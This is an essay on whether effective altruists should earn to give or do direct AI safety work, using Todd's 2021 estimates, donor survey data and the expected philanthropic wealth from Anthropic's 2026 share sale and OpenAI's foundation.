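Todd put figures on this choice in his 80,000 Hours article in 2021. He typically preferred a well-suited person in a supporting role, such as a research assistant or operations specialist, to someone donating $400,000 to $4 million a year. He thought a donor would have to give over $3 million, and often over $10 million, to match someone in a leading role, such as running a large project or evaluating grants. These were his own judgements, made when funding was near its peak, and he stressed that the figures varied hugely from person to person.

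Suppose direct work was as valuable in 2024 as in 2021, but a dollar given to the best unfunded projects did 1.5 to 3 times as much good, as Todd estimated for some kinds of work in the SFF's round. It then takes a smaller donation to match the same worker:

donation that matches the worker = 2021 figure ÷ increase in the value of a dollar

| Role | 2021 figure | Dollar worth 1.5 times as much | Dollar worth 3 times as much |
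|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting, low end | $400,000 | $267,000 | $133,000 |
| Supporting, high end | $4m | $2.67m | $1.33m |
| Leading, "over" | $3m | $2m | $1m |
| Leading, "often over" | $10m | $6.67m | $3.33m |

Someone giving $150,000 a year does more good than the worker in only one of these cases, and only slightly more. At the low end of supporting roles, if a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much, the worker does 1.8 times as much good as the donor. In every other case, the worker does more than 6 times as much good.

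Several assumptions favour the worker. The factor of 1.5 to 3 compares neglected projects with the ordinary funding bar of 2024, which was probably higher than in 2021. If the bar rose by half, as Todd guessed it had even before FTX failed, the combined factor is 2.25 to 4.5. The lowest-valued supporting role would then be worth $89,000 to $178,000, and a leading role valued at $3 million would still be worth at least $667,000.

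Direct workers also have to be paid from the same scarce money. Todd did not say whether he had subtracted their pay from his figures. If he hadn't, and a worker costs $100,000 a year, the two lowest figures in the table fall from $267,000 to $167,000 and from $133,000 to $33,000. The donor would then contribute about as much as the direct worker in the first case and much more in the second.

The expected length of the shortage favours direct work over earning to give. Todd expected the most pressing gaps to be better covered within a couple of years, while a new career may last 20. If a dollar is worth three times as much for two years and its usual value for the other 18, the average increase over the career is only 20%. A shortage like that is a good reason to donate sooner or to put off leaving a well-paid job, but a poor reason to start training for one.

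The biggest uncertainty is who else would do the job. If an organisation has a second candidate who is nearly as good, it pays a salary either way, and the person who takes the job adds only the difference in how well the two would do it. Rowe has guessed that this difference is worth less than $10,000 a year in donations for many junior roles, and perhaps more than $50,000 for more senior ones. On those figures, the $150,000 donor would have done more good by donating than by taking the job, even in 2021.

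Todd was valuing an additional good worker, so his figures and Rowe's measure different things. Which is closer to the truth depends on what the second candidate does next, as Parikh noted in the 2025 debate. If that person finds other useful work, the field gains almost a whole worker, but if they give up on the field, it gains only the difference between the two candidates. For a junior role, this can change the answer by a factor of 40, far more than scarcer money did.

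Todd valued a 10% chance of success in a leading role at $300,000 to $2 million a year. Dividing the lower figure by 1.5 to 3 gives $100,000 to $200,000, a range that includes our donor's $150,000. For someone with those odds, the shortage could have made earning to give the better choice. Todd added that people could learn a lot about their fit within a couple of years, which favours trying direct work first if the well-paid job will still be available later.

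Yonatan Cale suggested in Tremlett's debate that people apply to organisations they like and ask any that makes an offer whether it would rather have them or the money they could donate. 80,000 Hours gives similar advice. Vasco Grilo distrusted the answers, because an organisation that loses a worker can't be sure of getting that person's donations and so has a reason to ask for too much. He preferred to assume that a worker is worth what the organisation pays. But pay is better treated as a minimum, since an organisation has little reason to hire someone whose work is worth less than their salary.

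### How many people earned to give

Tremlett reports that about 15% of respondents to the 2024 survey of the movement by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, were earning to give. In the 2022 survey, 10% named it as their career plan, with the share under 6% among the most engaged members and about 16% among the less engaged. Earning to give may have become more common after FTX collapsed, but the 2022 figure counts plans rather than current jobs, and people define earning to give differently.

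Many of them gave little. David Moss, who works on the survey, reported in the debate that the median person earning to give in the 2020 data had donated $2,000, or 4.6% of their income. Only about 30% gave at least a tenth of their income. Some were new to the movement, and those who had joined between 2009 and 2014 gave a median of about $20,000. The $150,000 donor in the example is very unusual, and Rowe's $20,000 donors made up only about a fifth of the group.

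Records from Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities, show a similar pattern. In 2023 its platform recorded gifts of $10,000 or more from 823 people, only 48 of whom gave $100,000 or more. Some donors give elsewhere, so the true numbers are higher.

In a 2024 memo, one of its staff tentatively described earning to give as more underrated than overrated within the movement. That December, Giving What We Can's *Earning to Give (EtG) Pledge Club* invited people who were earning to give to get in touch, so that the organisation could learn who they were and whether they wanted a community. Giving What We Can closed the club on 22 April 2025 to focus on a new strategy, but it still believed in the idea and was looking for someone else to take it on.

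## The view that AI company wealth is ending the shortage

Many people in AI safety now expect money to become plentiful again, as it seemed to be in 2021. The founders and staff of AI companies have become very rich, and many have promised to give much of their wealth away. People at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have made the largest promises. Its founders and some of its employees have close ties to effective altruism.

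### How much they have promised

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company had sold 980 million of them at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. About half of its employees take part in a donation programme, in which the company matches pledges of shares three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff.

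| Source | Value at $83 a share | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112bn | The founders can revoke it |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70bn | Anthropic owns it and has set no timetable |
| Employees' pledged shares | $20bn | Most holders must wait up to 180 days |
| Anthropic's match | $46bn | It depends on the employees' gifts |

The founders' figure is from Pollard (2026), *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The last two rows are scaled down from estimates TechCrunch made when the share price was about $95.

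OpenAI's wealth is in fewer hands. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the company and owns 26% of it. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson 2026) valued that stake at about $130 billion. In July 2026, Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, estimated that the Anthropic and OpenAI money totaled perhaps $400 billion, with roughly half of it at the foundation (Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*). Olson's figure implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion, and Berger's well over $700 billion.

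### From pledges to grants

Very little of this money can reach a charity yet. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom. They may have to wait until November 2027 to sell most of their shares. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of theirs until spring 2027.

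The founders, at least, do not need to keep their shares to retain control of the company. Each can give away up to 98% of their shares and still help decide how the founders cast their joint controlling vote (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

When the restrictions end, donors may still wait. Many will probably use a donor-advised fund, an account that gives the donor a tax deduction at once and lets them choose charities later, with no deadline. In the discussion with Berger, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich said even in earlier waves of new wealth, rich people tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year. Berger thought 10% was reasonable for these donors. On $400 billion, Reich's rates would produce $4 billion to $6 billion a year, while Berger's would produce $40 billion. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has suggested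 $37 billion to $100 billion, according to the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work*.

Reich also thought these donors might give sooner than earlier ones, because people who expect AI to transform the world within 10 or 20 years have little reason to save their donations for later. Berger's impression was that donor-advised funds pay out about 20% of their assets a year on average, but Reich replied that this average includes accounts that pay out nothing for decades.

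Much of the money will go to causes other than AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions possible uses of the Public Benefit Fund, including large gifts to traditional non-profits, payments to particular groups of people and help for workers displaced by AI. Anthropic plans to keep its own safety research inside the company.

But AI safety is a small field. Its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, gave roughly $400 million in 2025, which is 1% of $40 billion or 10% of $4 billion. Donors could match that amount even if they are as slow as Reich fears and mostly prefer other causes.

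### Giving before the money arrives

In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman, who directs the biosecurity project SecureBio Detection, argued that donors who expected this money should give sooner. Kaufman imagined a charity that would receive $1 million from other people that year and $10 million the next. A donor with $200,000 has two options:

| Plan | Charity's budget this year | Charity's budget next year |
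|---|---|---|
| Give $200,000 now | $1.2m | $10m |
| Give $100,000 each year | $1.1m | $10.1m |

The plans differ only in when the second $100,000 arrives. It would add 9% to the charity's budget this year but 1% next year. If doubling a charity's budget halves the value of an extra dollar, the second $100,000 would do nearly nine times as much good now as a year later.

Early money can also help a charity prepare for larger donations. Kaufman had learned from running a project that programmes take time to grow, so a charity that hires and trains people this year can make better use of $10 million next year. Kaufman usually gave away 50% and was considering drawing on savings to give more.

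Kaufman acknowledged that Anthropic could fail, that its staff might have to wait years to sell their shares, and that they might prefer different causes. Anthropic went public sooner than expected. In a forecasting market that Kaufman cited, the most likely date was around June 2027. People were then talking of a $300 billion valuation, a fifth of the eventual figure.

One reader objected that the largest funders could see the same money coming, so they should already have moved their own spending forward until a dollar did about as much good in one year as in the next. This seems to be happening to some extent. Berger said Coefficient Giving wanted to spend faster because of the expected money, and it plans to give $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. So the advantage of giving early is probably well below a factor of nine, though it should last at least until employees can sell in the spring.

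Kaufman's argument is about money people already have. Someone who starts training for a well-paid job now will make most of their donations after the new money arrives. Suppose they give the same amount every year for 20 years, while other funding rises tenfold after the first year and stays there. On the same assumption about the value of a dollar, their donations do about 15% as much good as they would have if funding had stayed flat. If the rise has a 50% chance, the expected figure is 57%, and most of that good comes from cases where funding doesn't rise.

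In February 2026, Sam Anschell of Coefficient Giving expected earning to give to become less valuable and thought it was a great time to move into direct work, especially to start organisations that could later use a lot of money. People who gain experience now could fill senior posts when funding grows. Anschell planned to give the same advice to students in a university effective altruism group.

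However, direct work that depends on the new money is also risky. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum recalled that people left well-paid jobs to start AI safety projects when the FTX money appeared, then had to compete for much less money a few months later. An employee unsure about leaving a good job could wait until mid-2027, when it will be clearer what the shares are worth and whether their owners are giving.

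Anschell also wanted organisations to spend more on legal compliance, conflict-of-interest rules and checks on new staff. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* says that when FTX collapsed in 2022, the movement had only begun to discuss how so much money was changing it.

### Who will choose the grants?

In 2026 the LTFF, which had appealed for donations three years earlier, announced that it would close, though not for lack of money. When the fund began in 2017, few others made grants in AI safety, but several funders now run large programmes for the same kinds of applicant. The fund's managers also had other work they thought was more valuable. Some of their favourite grants, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, had created a lot of legal work and risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund.

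The LTFF's managers decided to close the fund rather than pass on the name, because donors had trusted their judgement in particular. They planned to distribute up to three-quarters of the remaining money themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new programme started by Oliver Habryka. Lightcone Commons uses the SFF's ranking method, in which each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. Its first round was expected to pay out $15 million to $25 million. The rest of the LTFF's money would go to the new Transformative AI Fund, which accepts applications at any time and can make small grants to individuals.

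Coefficient Giving's figures support 80,000 Hours' view that the field has too few grantmakers. Coefficient Giving had only three people investigating technical safety grants in late 2025, and one of its staff thought there were 30 to 60 serious evaluators of AI safety grants worldwide. Its technical safety grants grew from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, roughly in proportion to the size of the team, while the good done per dollar stayed about the same. That suggests there were many good projects in 2024 that nobody had time to assess.

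The manager who wrote the LTFF's announcement thought that spending billions well depended less on evaluators' hours than on people in AI safety getting better at noticing important things that others had missed, and then acting on them decisively. Partly for this reason, the fund had relied on people who spent most of their time on direct work and only a little on grants.

Both views are plausible, since they concern different amounts of money. A few more evaluators could find another $100 million of good grants among existing proposals, but spending billions well would require projects that nobody has proposed yet. In either case, a person with good judgement about AI safety could probably do more as a grantmaker or founder than as one more donor.

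### Work the new money may miss

Political advocacy may stay short of money while research has plenty. Anthropic matches its employees' gifts only when they go to charities, and US law limits how much charities can lobby. The company has also ruled out using the Public Benefit Fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving. The law also limits how much each person can give directly to a candidate, so one billionaire can't replace a thousand of Rowe's mid-sized donors.

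Still, some AI money is already going into politics. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports $401,250 in donations from Anthropic employees to four politicians' campaigns by March. Advocates whose aims suit Anthropic may therefore be well funded, and the funding gap is likely to be widest for those who want AI companies to stop or slow down.

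Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, wrote that groups such as PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, were unlikely to get much of the Anthropic money. People who work at Anthropic mostly believe in its approach, so even donors who aren't cynical will tend to fund research and policy work that fits it.

The problem is most serious for organisations that scrutinise AI companies. In February 2026, Anthropic recommended that major developers have independent bodies review their safety claims, and said that these reviewers should have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Holden Karnofsky, who now works there, noted that its employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of non-profit that might do the reviews. A reviewer's funding could then depend on Anthropic's share price even if it took no money from the company.

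METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, does not accept money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It has turned down donations in order to protect its independence. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, takes money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI, three other research and advocacy groups, had no published policy on donations from AI company employees.

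Even Coefficient Giving has had a link to Anthropic, because Moskovitz was an early investor. He and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally.

Thousands of employees will not all think alike, and some may fund Anthropic's critics. Governments and older foundations also pay for some AI safety work. One critic proposed a way to test the worry. If it is right, then within five years Anthropic shares should supply more than 40% of the money for AI safety non-profits, and groups that have called for binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than the rest. Until there is better evidence, donors with no stake in AI companies have good reason to support the organisations that watch those companies.

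### Depending on one share price

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. Each $1 drop in the share price cuts the value of the founders' pledge by about $1.35 billion, more than Coefficient Giving expects to give to AI safety in all of 2026. On that basis, the pledge lost about $32 billion over those three days.

Single shares are often poor long-term investments. *Most donors get risk wrong* cites research on about 26,000 US shares since 1926, most of which returned less over their lifetimes than one-month government bills. The market's entire net gain came from 4% of companies. Anthropic may be one of those companies, but a charity's budget shouldn't depend on it.

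FTX's grantees also relied on one young company, but the two cases differ. Bankman-Fried went to prison for fraud, while Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and must now publish its accounts. If Anthropic's shares collapsed, future donations would shrink. Some FTX grantees feared they would have to return their grants, but Kaufman told Transformer that charities would not have to return gifts of honestly earned shares.

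There are also far more new donors than there were FTX founders. That protects charities if one person loses interest, but it won't help much if everyone holds the same shares and the price falls. This risk should ease as employees sell shares and diversify, though the founders must wait longer. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth offers limited protection, since a slump in the AI industry would probably hurt both companies.

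This leaves a case for some people to earn to give outside the AI industry. A doctor or lawyer could keep donating after a crash, when each dollar would matter most, whereas someone who joins an AI company in order to donate would have the most to give when the field already had plenty of money.
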